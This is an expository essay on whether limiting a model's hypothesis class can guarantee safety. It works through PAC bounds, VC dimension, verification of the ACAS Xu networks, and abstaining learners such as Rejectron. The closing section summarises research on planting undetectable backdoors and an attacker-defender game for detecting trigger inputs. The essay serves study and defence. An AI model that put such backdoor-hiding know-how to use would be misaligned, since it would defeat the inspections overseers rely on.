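# Can restricting a model's hypothesis class ever serve as a real safety guarantee?

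## What is a hypothesis class, and what would count as a safety guarantee?

In machine learning, a hypothesis class is the set of functions that a learning system can represent. Training uses data to pick one function from that set and can never produce one outside it. The class may be tiny (all straight lines through one point) or vast (everything a large neural network can compute with some setting of its weights, the numbers adjusted in training). Designers fix the class when they choose the form of the model, often without thinking of it as a choice.

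Most research on hypothesis classes concerns accuracy, specifically how rich a class should be for the learner to do well on cases it has not met. The choice of class also matters for safety, because if a harmful behaviour corresponds to a function outside the class, no dataset or training objective can produce it. That sounds firmer than anything testing can offer, and other branches of engineering have benefited from firm assurances. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) now has an entry for "guaranteed safety by design". Restricting the hypothesis class is about the simplest way to try to get such a guarantee.

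### Threshold rules on one sensor

Take a boiler with a single pressure gauge and a controller that must decide, at each reading, whether to shut off the burner. An engineer goes through old logs and marks each reading "safe" or "dangerous". These marked readings are the training data. The learner is the procedure that turns them into a rule, and training is a run of that procedure. Suppose the designer allows only threshold rules:

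h_a(x) = 1 (shut off) if x ≥ a, and 0 (carry on) if x < a.

The hypothesis class H is the set of all these rules, one for each number a. In the standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) use nearly the same class to show that a learner can succeed even with infinitely many candidate rules. They also stress that the designer must choose the class before seeing the data, based on what is already known about the problem.

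Say the highest reading marked safe is 7 bar and the lowest marked dangerous is 9. Every threshold above 7 and up to 9 then fits the logs perfectly. The logs cannot decide between them, so the learner's own make-up has to. It might take the midpoint, or the lowest whole number that fits. A learner's tendency to pick some functions in its class over others that fit the data equally well is its inductive bias. (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the term more widely, and count the restriction to H as an inductive bias too. For safety it pays to keep the two apart, because a tendency can give way to contrary data and a restriction cannot.)

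We can say a fair amount about this controller before training. Whatever a turns out to be, a rule that shuts off at 8 bar also shuts off at 8.1 and at 20. But H also contains controllers that don't shut off at 12 bar, such as h_15. The designer can exclude them by restricting the class to thresholds of 10 or less, so that every remaining rule shuts off at every reading of 10 bar or more. A saboteur who mislabels the logs can still push the threshold up to 10, which is unsafe if the boiler's real limit is 7.5, but no mislabelling will produce a controller that fails to shut off at 12.

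### The logical form

Write φ for the specification, the property that the designers want. A class-wide guarantee has the form:

for every h in H, h satisfies φ.

Developers are more often in a position to argue for something like this:

for most training samples S, the function that the learner picks from S satisfies φ.

The weaker claim depends on a sample and a learner, and the word "most" relies on an assumption about where samples come from. Developers can be wrong about any of these. The class-wide claim is appealing because it depends on none of them, so it still holds if the data is poisoned, the objective is badly chosen or the optimiser stops too early. But it requires φ to hold for every function in H, however unlikely training is to find it. Adding one bad function to a billion good ones makes the class-wide claim false, even though "training will probably pick a safe h" may be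 as true as before.

A third claim, that the one function h produced by training satisfies φ, lies between these two. Neural network verification tries to prove claims of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the current state of the art. Each problem in the contest consists of a trained network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The competing program must either prove that every allowed input gives an output that meets the condition or find one that doesn't. A program earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. After seven annual contests, the organisers still call verification an open problem. A proof about one network also stops applying when the network is retrained, whereas a class-wide guarantee still holds as long as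 the class stays the same.

The functions in any proof about a hypothesis class may differ from the functions that the software computes. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives an example. Designers build convolutional networks, a type of image model, so that shifting the picture shifts the network's response by the same amount. In practice, aliasing, an artefact of sampling images on a coarse grid, breaks this symmetry. Vision transformers, whose design doesn't impose the symmetry, can come closer to it after training than convolutional networks do.

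### Measures that leave the class alone

Several familiar safety measures resemble restriction but are not. The closest is a penalty on complex functions. Wilson's running example is a polynomial with many terms, which the learner fits by minimising the misfit to the data plus a penalty Σ γ^j w_j², where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. This penalises higher powers more heavily, so the curve stays simple unless a more complex one fits the data well enough to outweigh the penalty. Wilson prefers this to restriction, with good reason as far as accuracy goes. In Wilson's tests, a penalised fifteenth-order polynomial did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-order polynomial, for every size of dataset. But the penalty can't guarantee safety because it works, in Wilson's words, "without entirely ruling out any solution". If the boiler controller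 is penalised for high thresholds, enough log entries that mark 12 bar as safe will still outweigh the penalty.

Filtering the training data changes which examples the learner gets, but not which rules it can represent. If we delete every log entry above 10 bar, h_15 is still in the full class of threshold rules. If the remaining entries are all labeled "safe", h_15 also fits them perfectly.

Training a language model to refuse certain requests moves it from one function to another inside the same class, and further training can move it back. Developers also don't know in advance which requests the model will refuse, partly because a new prompt can make the same weights compute a new function. Dalrymple and colleagues note that evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) add in *AI safety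 is not a model property* that even perfectly reliable refusals would miss much misuse. For example, the text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the malicious content is on the page it links to. The model has no access to that page, so to reliably refuse to write phishing emails, it would have to refuse to write any emails.

An output filter acts after the model has computed its answer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) separates interventions in training and design from monitoring and other controls that limit the harm from an imperfect system, and an output filter belongs to the second group. But a fixed filter that is simple enough to check also amounts to a restriction on the combined system of model and filter. For example, if the boiler has a mechanical cut-off at 10 bar, the controller's class is unchanged, but the controller and cut-off together have the property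 that the cap on thresholds secured, even if the gauge sticks. A filter that is itself a trained classifier does not amount to such a restriction, because we would again need to know which function training picked for it.

### Low average error

So far φ has stood for any property. What people call safety guarantees vary widely in strength, and the weakest in common use is a bound on average error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define the error of a rule as the probability that it gives the wrong answer on an input drawn at random from some distribution D. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, the rule the learner picks has error at most ε. The δ allows for misleading samples. In their textbook's example, a newcomer to an island where 70 percent of the papayas are tasty happens to try only bad ones and concludes that all papayas are bad.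 The ε allows for the mistakes that remain even when the sample is representative. The number of examples needed for a given ε and δ depends on the richness of the class, which theorists measure by its VC dimension.

Such a bound limits the total number of mistakes. If ε is one in a thousand, a million decisions will produce at most a thousand mistakes, which may be enough of a guarantee for a spam filter. The bound doesn't specify which inputs those mistakes fall on or how much harm each one does. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from this problem: training for average performance can fail to control rare events, and a catastrophic input may be so rare that billions of samples would not contain one.

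The bound also depends on two assumptions. The first is that inputs in use come from the same distribution as inputs in training. When they don't, the difference is called distribution shift. Suppose the boiler's real limit is 7.5 bar and the learner has settled on 8. The controller errs only between 7.5 and 8, where the old plant hardly ever ran. If the operators start running it harder, readings may stay in that range all day, and a rule that had a tiny average error will then usually be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car with a million safe test miles, whose record stops being a guide once human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars. They advise developers of powerful AI to assume that shift will occur, because using such systems creates situations without precedent.

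The simplest theorems also assume realizability, which means that the true function is in the class. This assumption fails for the boiler if very low pressure is dangerous too, for example because it indicates a leak. The correct rule then shuts the boiler off when pressure is too high or too low. No threshold rule can do that, so more data will not help. Theorems that don't assume realizability guarantee only that the error will not be much worse than that of the best function in the class, and even that function may perform poorly.

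A class-wide guarantee needs neither assumption. Every rule with a threshold of 10 bar or less shuts off at 12 bar, whatever readings occur in use and whether or not the true rule is a threshold. Low average error is almost never a class-wide property, because a class rich enough to contain the right rule for one boiler will also contain the wrong rule for another, and telling them apart requires data.

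### Good behaviour on every input

Properties that can hold across a whole class usually have a different form, which the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives as "for any input x, the neural network produces an output that ...". *SpecRepair* (2021), a paper on repairing networks that break such properties, formally defines a property as a pair of sets, X_φ and Y_φ. A network satisfies the property if every input in X_φ leads to an output in Y_φ. For the boiler, X_φ is all readings of 10 bar or more and Y_φ contains only the output "shut off".

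The property holds for every input in X_φ, regardless of how often the input occurs or who chose it. It still holds if an attacker picks the worst input in X_φ, or if the input distribution shifts, as long as the new inputs stay inside X_φ.

It is hard to write down a property worth having. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications that relate inputs to outputs from specifications that relate inputs to outcomes, and most of what people mean by harm concerns outcomes. Whether a chatbot's advice injures someone depends on facts about that person and the world that are not in the text. Proving anything about outcomes therefore also requires a world model, a mathematical description of the effects of the system's outputs.

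### Good behaviour of the whole system over time

A user of a collision-avoidance system wants to know that the aircraft will not collide, and no property of a single output establishes that. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied a case where a system can meet a weaker one of the three guarantees without meeting a stronger one. ACAS Xu gives turn advice to unmanned aircraft. Its designers first computed the advice as a huge table, then proposed replacing it with 45 small neural networks that take up a thousandth of the space.

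The networks looked good on average. In 1.5 million simulated encounters with noise in sensing and control, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about one in ten thousand. Other researchers worked on properties that hold for every input, such as always advising a turn when another aircraft is dead ahead and closing. Bak and Tran searched for near-collisions directly. They started from every state in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backwards second by second to look for a path from a legitimate starting position. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight. Their search usually took less than a minute to find near-collisions. In one, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks advise a turn that takes it back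 in. Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. For encounters in which the aircraft start at different heights, a batch of 1.5 million simulations under the same ideal assumptions found 0.07 near-collisions on average.

Errors can also grow over time, because a system's outputs affect its later inputs. A robot trained to copy an expert has seen only the states that the expert visited. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how small errors carry the robot into unfamiliar states, where it makes further errors, so that the system causes its own distribution shift. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which disturbances die away by themselves, but any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns from demonstrations alone still makes errors in use that exceed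 its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the number of steps. This bound holds for the whole class of smooth, deterministic policies, whichever algorithm picked the policy, but it guarantees large errors rather than safety. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem, and less simple policies can too, for instance ones that commit to several actions at a time.

A guarantee about the whole system therefore needs a world model, and can be no better than that model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification inside the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent.

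Bak and Tran did obtain one proof of safety, with the help of a restriction. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the networks. The controller then behaved like a large lookup table, which they could check by running it on each grid cell in turn. For an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes of computing and proved that the rounded system never comes too close to a straight-flying intruder. The proof does not cover the unrounded networks or slower aircraft. Rounding limited the possible controllers to a class simple enough to check, but it did not make them safe by itself, since a lookup table on the same grid could still steer towards the intruder.

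## Does a small class mean few mistakes?

Up to a point it does, and a short proof shows why. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite class H a function that fits every training example. Assume that the m examples are drawn independently from a distribution D, that later inputs also come from D, and that the true function is in H (realizability). Call a function bad if its error on D exceeds ε. The learner can return a bad function only if some bad function in H fits all m examples.

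A single bad function gives the right answer on a random input with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore survives m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad functions, and the probability that at least one survives can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. So

P(some bad function fits all m examples) ≤ |H| e^(−εm).

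If we require the right-hand side to be at most δ and solve for m, we get

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every function in H that fits the data has error at most ε, so the bound holds whichever of them the learner returns.

If 20 on-off switches determine the function, H has 2^20 members, about a million, and ln|H| is 13.9. With ε = δ = 0.001, ln(1/δ) is 6.9, and the bound requires about 20,800 examples. A network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has a description 128 billion bits long, so ln|H| is about 8.9 × 10^10. The bound then requires about 9 × 10^13 examples, which would take nearly three million years to label at one per second.

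Class size matters less than it may seem from these two figures, because the number of examples needed depends on class size only through its logarithm. At ε = 0.001, halving a class reduces that number by 693, whether the class started with a million members or a trillion. Cutting ε to a tenth multiplies the number by ten. A designer with the 20-switch class who wants no more than one expected mistake per million decisions needs 20.8 million examples.

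Even at ε = 0.001, all the mistakes may fall on the cases that matter. Suppose the boiler's pressure exceeds 10 bar in one reading out of 10,000. A controller that handles every other reading correctly but never shuts off above 10 bar has an error of 0.0001, a tenth of what the bound permits. The chance that 20,800 logged readings include none above 10 bar is about one in eight, and this controller would then fit the logs perfectly. Someone who plants an exception on purpose can make it far rarer than one in 10,000.

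### Small classes of bad functions

The smallest useful test case is a class with one member, the controller that never shuts off. No class could be smaller, and no data can improve the result. Realizability is false here, so the bound above doesn't apply, but a related theorem does. Write L_S(h) for the error of h on the training sample and L_D(h) for its true error. For a small enough class and a large enough sample, with probability at least 1 − δ,

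for every h in H, |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε.

Theorists call this uniform convergence. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, gloss it as "what you see is what you get". It is worth having because the useless controller will fail on about the same share of readings in the logs as in later use, so its designers will probably notice. The formula covers every h in H, as a class-wide guarantee would, but it guarantees only that each function's training record is representative, so a function with a record of doing harm also satisfies it if that record is representative.

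A small class keeps the chosen function's error close to that of the best function in H, but shrinking the class can raise the best function's error and cannot lower it. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that theorems bound only the difference between these two errors.

Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a small class can consist entirely of complicated functions and keep the same guarantee. For example, a learner that chooses among any thousand large neural networks, with weights fixed before anyone looks at the data, needs only 13,800 examples at ε = δ = 0.001. That is fewer than for the 20 switches, though perhaps nobody understands how any of the networks works.

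### VC dimension

The finite-class bound gives no guarantee for the boiler's threshold rules, because there are infinitely many of them, yet they are easy to learn. How easy an infinite class is to learn depends on how many different patterns of answers its members can produce on a given set of inputs.

A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs 0 or 1, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single reading, since a threshold can lie above or below it, but they can't shatter two, because no threshold shuts the boiler off at the lower reading and leaves it on at the higher. Rules that shut the boiler off inside some interval have VC dimension 2, since they can't label the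 outer two of three readings 1 and the middle one 0. The class containing only the useless controller has VC dimension 0, since it can't give any input both labels.

A class of yes-or-no rules has uniform convergence under every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. When the true function is in the class, the number of examples needed grows roughly as d/ε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the error rate allowed.

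It is tempting to read the dimension off the number of parameters, and for threshold rules that happens to work. But consider the rules that output 1 when sin(ax) is positive and 0 otherwise. They have one parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension. To see why, take the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and suppose we want the labels 1, 0, 1. Setting a = 101π does it:

- at x = 0.1, ax = 10.1π, and the sine is positive
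- at x = 0.01, ax = 1.01π, and the sine is negative
- at x = 0.001, ax = 0.101π, and the sine is positive.

Setting a = 1011π gives the opposite labels, 0, 1, 0. In general, a is π times a whole number, which is 1, plus 10 if the first input should get a 0, plus 100 if the second should, plus 1,000 if the third should, and so on. The digits of that one number store the whole list of labels, however long it is.

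The trick needs the parameter a to have unlimited precision. A computer that stores a in 64 bits can represent at most 2^64 of these rules. Shattering k inputs takes 2^k different rules, so the VC dimension is at most 64. The number of bits used to describe a rule limits how rich the class can be, so a parameter count is a guide to richness only if we also know how many bits each parameter can hold.

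### Networks that fit random labels

By the mid-2010s, networks were classifying images well in conditions where these bounds gave no useful guarantee. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones and trained ordinary networks with the usual settings. An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters fit 100 percent of the random labels but scored 9.8 percent on new images, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 percent in training and scored 86 percent on new images, or 89 percent with standard aids such as random cropping.

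When Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise, networks still fitted the labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network matched 95 percent of about a million random labels. The researchers also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n inputs with d measurements each.

The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same class and training procedure, and differed only in their labels. A measure that depends on the class alone therefore can't explain why one run led to good predictions and the other to guesses. Sterkenburg and colleagues reject the reply that training only ever reaches a small part of the class, because a network trained on random labels would then have done badly on the training images as well as on new ones.

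The experiment matters for safety because it shows how little an ordinary network's class excludes. If training can fit arbitrary labels on tens of thousands of pictures, the class presumably contains any pattern of wrong answers a saboteur might want for them. The networks that did well on new images did so because of their data and inductive bias.

### Preferences within a large class

Wilson, whose penalised polynomials appeared earlier, calls a preference of that kind a soft inductive bias, and thinks that the random-label result should not have surprised anyone. Older theory already covers a flexible class combined with such a preference. Before seeing the data, give every function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, for error rates, with probability at least 1 − δ every h satisfies

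L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. The proof resembles the one for finite classes, except that it divides the allowance δ among the functions according to weight. If all members of a finite class get equal weight, ln(1/P(h)) becomes ln|H| and the size of the class is back. If shorter descriptions get more weight, a function that compresses to a small file has a good bound even inside an enormous class.

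The bound can be computed in practice by training the network, measuring its training error, and compressing it to find its file size. Wilson cites a result of this kind that bounds the error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10, with 95 percent confidence. A network that has memorised random labels doesn't compress well, so its bound is loose, as it should be. Soft preferences can also match hard limits on problems that suit the hard limits. In work on molecules, whose properties don't change when they rotate, a preference for functions with that symmetry did as well as building the symmetry in. Where the data had only an approximate symmetry, or none, the preference did much better.

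Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the soft-preference story as an explanation of why networks predict well. The same function can have a long description in one encoding and a short one in another. The compression bounds are valid, but they are tight only when the functions that fit the data are short in the chosen encoding, which is an assumption about the world. The older theorems about small classes need no such assumption to show that training error is a fair guide to error on new data. The soft-preference story is therefore an incomplete explanation.

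A simple rule can also be harmful. "Shut off at 15 bar" is about as short as "shut off at 8 bar", even when only the lower limit is safe.

### Learning with the option to abstain

If inputs in use can come from anywhere, a learner that must always answer has no guarantee. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) explains that an adversary who finds one input the classifier gets wrong can submit it repeatedly. The paper therefore lets the learner abstain, which makes a small class useful in a new way.

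The boiler shows the idea at its best. All the threshold rules that fit the logs agree up to 7 bar and from 9 bar upwards, and differ only in between. A controller can follow the rules where they agree and call an operator where they don't. If the true rule is a threshold, this controller never gives a wrong answer, whichever readings occur and whoever chooses them. This depends on the restriction to thresholds, because an unrestricted class contains a function that fits the logs but gives the wrong answer at 12 bar.

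Richer classes are less obliging. Rivest and Sloan asked for the same thing in general in 1988, no mistakes and few abstentions. By Goldwasser and colleagues' account, Kivinen showed two years later that even for rectangles it can take exponentially many examples. Goldwasser and colleagues settle for few mistakes instead of none. Their learner receives n labelled examples from a training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from a test distribution Q, which may be anything. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works like this:

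1. Train a classifier h that fits the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rival c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, not counting those already rejected.
3. If there is such a rival, reject all inputs on which it disagrees with h and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the accepted test inputs. The true function f is in the class and agrees with h on the training examples, so if h were wrong more often than that, f would qualify as a rival and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so if the class has low VC dimension, it will seldom reject fresh inputs from P.

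The theorem puts numbers on this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier errs on at most 2ε\* of inputs from Q and rejects at most ε\* of inputs from P, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For a class of VC dimension 10, a million labelled examples, a million unlabelled test inputs and δ = 0.001, ε\* is 3.4 percent. So the bound allows errors on almost 7 percent of test inputs, which is a lot after a million examples. Without distribution shift, error falls roughly in proportion to d/n. With shift, the sum of errors and rejections falls only as √(d/n), so making that sum ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can improve on this rate.

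### The price in abstentions

The theorem limits how often the learner rejects ordinary inputs, which come from P. For inputs from Q, the limit is the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If they don't overlap, the learner may reject every input from Q. If the boiler ran at 8 bar all day, for example, the learner would call the operator all day. Abstaining is only as safe as what happens next, and some systems have no safe way to abstain. An aircraft on a collision course will hit something if its controller gives no advice.

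Three further conditions apply. The right answers must stay the same between training and use. The learner must see a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides what to reject, which suits a nightly review of uploaded images better than a controller that has to act on each reading as it arrives. The true function must also be in the class. If the best available rule errs on a fraction η of each of the training and test distributions, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on test inputs and its rejection rate on ordinary ones are both below √(η/8). When η is 1 percent, this limit is about 3.5 percent.

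Later work relaxes some of this. In *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), inputs arrive one at a time and an adversary adds correctly labelled inputs of its own. If the class has finite VC dimension and the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, mistakes and penalised abstentions both shrink toward zero as a share of all inputs. Abstentions on the adversary's inputs aren't penalised. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) removes the need to know the distribution, but its result for all classes of finite VC dimension holds only against an adversary who can't react to the learner. Against one who can, the proof covers only some of these classes, and whether the result extends to the rest is an open question. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends abstention to imitation learning, where the system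 copies an expert's actions and the dynamics of its surroundings may change arbitrarily. The learner samples a few "validator" policies from its pool of candidates and uses them to check unlabelled test trajectories.

### The price in computing time

Low VC dimension limits the number of examples needed but not the computing time, and step 2 of Rejectron can be very slow. Searching for a rival amounts to finding the function in the class that makes the fewest errors on an arbitrary labelled dataset. This is NP-hard even for some very simple classes, which means the running time of every known method explodes as the problem grows.

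Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan looked for an approach that needs less computation in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023). Their learner accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. It first runs a test on labelled training samples and unlabelled test samples, as described in the follow-up *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024). If it accepts, its classifier must have low error on the test distribution. It must accept when the training and test distributions are the same, so it can't satisfy the definition by rejecting everything. The 2023 paper gives efficient algorithms for several classes under well-behaved training distributions such as the Gaussian. It also proves that for some classes, including convex sets, learning with this check is harder than ordinary learning.

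Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, when the training distribution can be anything, an efficient method for rejecting whole test sets yields an efficient method for rejecting single inputs, and vice versa. The first direction is surprising because rejecting a whole test set looks much cruder. Its proof starts from a learner that has rejected a test set. That learner has distinguished the training distribution P from the test distribution Q using some number of samples, so a single input must carry a little evidence about which distribution it came from. The proof amplifies that evidence until it can be used to divide the inputs into regions. The resulting learner rejects the regions that contain almost only test inputs, and runs the original learner separately on regions where the original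 learner accepts.

Halfspaces, the rules that cut a space in two with a flat boundary, are among the simplest classes in use, with a VC dimension only one more than the number of measurements. The equivalence implies that learning them with either kind of rejection, under an arbitrary training distribution, is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas (rules of the form "A and B, or C and D, or ..."). Klivans and colleagues still described learning DNF formulas as a long-standing open problem in May 2026. They also showed that the learner can avoid this difficulty if it can obtain the correct label of any point it chooses before it receives the test set. It can then locate the flat boundary closely and abstain only near it.

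One can instead assume that the training distribution is well-behaved. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption for learners that can reject individual inputs. Its algorithm looks for simple polynomials that score the test inputs much higher than the training inputs, and discards the inputs responsible.

| Class | Training distribution | Earlier running time | New running time |
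|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of quadratic polynomials | Uniform on strings of d bits | Exponential in d | Polynomial in d |
| Combinations of a fixed number of halfspaces | Log-concave (bell-shaped and similar) | No known algorithm | Polynomial in d |
| DNF formulas with s terms | Uniform on strings of d bits | About d^√s | About d^(log² s) |

These are large gains in theory, but the guarantee weakens quickly when no rule in the class fits the training data perfectly. The error it allows depends on the best rule's training error divided by the permitted rejection rate. If the best rule errs on 0.1 percent of training inputs and the designers let the model reject 1 percent of ordinary inputs, the guarantee of Chandrasekaran and colleagues allows errors on 20 percent of test inputs or more.

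### Abstention with large networks

Rejectron is useless with a network that can fit any labels. The network's class contains a function that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on every new test input, so Rejectron would reject the entire test set in the first round. The proof still holds in this case, but the resulting system never answers.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified method that suits networks better. They trained one classifier to recognise handwritten letters and another to tell training inputs from test inputs, then rejected any input that the second confidently classed as a test input. Half of one test set consisted of near-copies of a few letters that the first classifier got wrong. SelectiveNet, a network that learns to abstain without seeing any test inputs, had an error rate of 77 percent on this set. The simplified method, with a suitable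 cut-off, kept both errors and unnecessary rejections low. But that result covers only eight letters and a particular attack, and the theorem about classes of low VC dimension does not explain it.

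## Can a small class still hide a rare, harmful exception?

It can, even when the VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way) is only 1. Suppose an electronic lock reads a 40-bit code and opens for exactly one. The class of all such locks has about a trillion members, one per code, but its VC dimension is 1 because no lock opens for two codes. Any two locks give the same answer on all but two codes. If a burglar swaps the owner's lock for one that opens to a different code, a billion tests with random codes have about a one in 550 chance of revealing the difference.

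The boiler's threshold rules also have VC dimension 1, but none of them contains an isolated exception, because a rule that shuts the boiler off at 8 bar also shuts it off at every higher reading. The shape of the functions prevents isolated exceptions, and VC dimension doesn't measure that shape.

A low VC dimension may still make exceptions easier to catch. Inspecting the model before use does not catch them reliably. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a dishonest trainer can make changes that no efficient inspection will reveal, even in quite simple families of models. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study an easier task, in which the inspector checks each input as it arrives and decides whether it is a trigger.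 A trigger is a rare input on which someone has altered the model's behaviour, and the alteration is called a backdoor.

### The game

In work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues define the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class F of yes-or-no rules and a tolerance ε.

1. The attacker, who also knows the defender's method, picks a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
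2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker looks at x\* and picks an altered function f\*, also from F. It must disagree with f at x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives, which is either f with a fresh random input from D or f\* with the trigger x\*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. The right answer is to accept f and reject f\*.

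The defender gets a full description of the function, and can draw more inputs from D and run the function on them. But the defender never sees f and f\* side by side, and has no trusted labels to check the outputs against. If the attacker can't find an f\* that meets the conditions in step 3, the defender can't lose on that side of the coin toss. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

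The class matters in step 3, where the attacker has to find f\* inside F. If F contained every function, the attacker could take any f and change its answer only at x\*.

### Why chance has to draw the trigger

If the attacker could see x\* before choosing f in the lock example, it would make the original, f, the lock that opens for x\*, and the altered version, f\*, a lock that opens for some other random code. These disagree at x\*, as the rules require. The defender then receives either f with a random code or f\* with x\*. Either way, the defender has a lock that opens for one random code and an unrelated random code that almost certainly doesn't open it. The two cases are indistinguishable, so no defender can do better than guess, even though the VC dimension is 1.

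This trick fails if the attacker must commit to f before the draw. The random code x\* will almost certainly not open f, so f\* has to be the one lock in the class that x\* opens. The defender can then reject whenever the code opens the lock. If codes are uniformly random, this raises a false alarm on about one in a trillion ordinary inputs.

### The best confidence a defender can reach

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can reach a confidence of

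max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

and no more, where d is the VC dimension of F. The symbol Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". Their full proof gives the constants: the best confidence is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that it never falls below 1/2.

For a class of VC dimension 1,000, the defender's best possible confidence is between 98.5 and 99.95 percent if f\* may differ from f on one input in a million. If f\* may differ on one input in ten thousand, the proof shows only that the best confidence is between 50 and 95 percent. At one input in a thousand, it is between 50 and 50.05 percent, which is almost no better than guessing by coin toss.

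So rarer exceptions are easier to catch in this game, though they are harder to catch in testing, where the tester has to find them by chance. The defender already has the suspicious input and only needs to work out what f would have answered. The smaller ε is, the more closely f\* matches f, and the more the defender can learn about f by studying f\*.

The proof turns this into a procedure for the defender, who receives a function f′ and an input x′. The defender draws random inputs from D, labels them by running f′, and uses these examples to predict the label of x′. If the prediction differs from f′(x′), that is evidence of tampering. To make the prediction, the proof uses a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Given m − 1 labelled examples, the method mislabels a new random input with probability at most d/m. This bound applies to f at the trigger because the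 attacker fixed f before x\* was drawn at random.

A larger sample makes d/m smaller, but it is also more likely to include an input on which f\* and f disagree, and the label on one such input can spoil the prediction. The chance of including one is at most (m − 1)ε. Christiano and colleagues set m to about 1/(5ε), which keeps this chance to at most one in five. The defender then repeats the prediction many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, so that the spoiled samples are outvoted.

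With d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, m is about 200,000, and a prediction from an unspoiled sample is wrong with probability at most 0.5 percent. The votes aren't fully independent, since they all concern the same x′, which may be a hard input to predict. Allowing for this, the proof bounds the chance of a wrong verdict at 1 percent for an ordinary input and 2 percent for a trigger, or 1.5 percent on average. With 2,000 votes, the risk that spoiled samples change the verdict adds less than 0.005 percentage points to the bound for triggers.

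If ε is one in a thousand, m is only about 200, which is far too few examples for a class that can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way. The ratio d/m is then 5, which is useless as a bound on a probability. A larger sample doesn't help, because 10,000 inputs would almost certainly include some on which f\* and f disagree.

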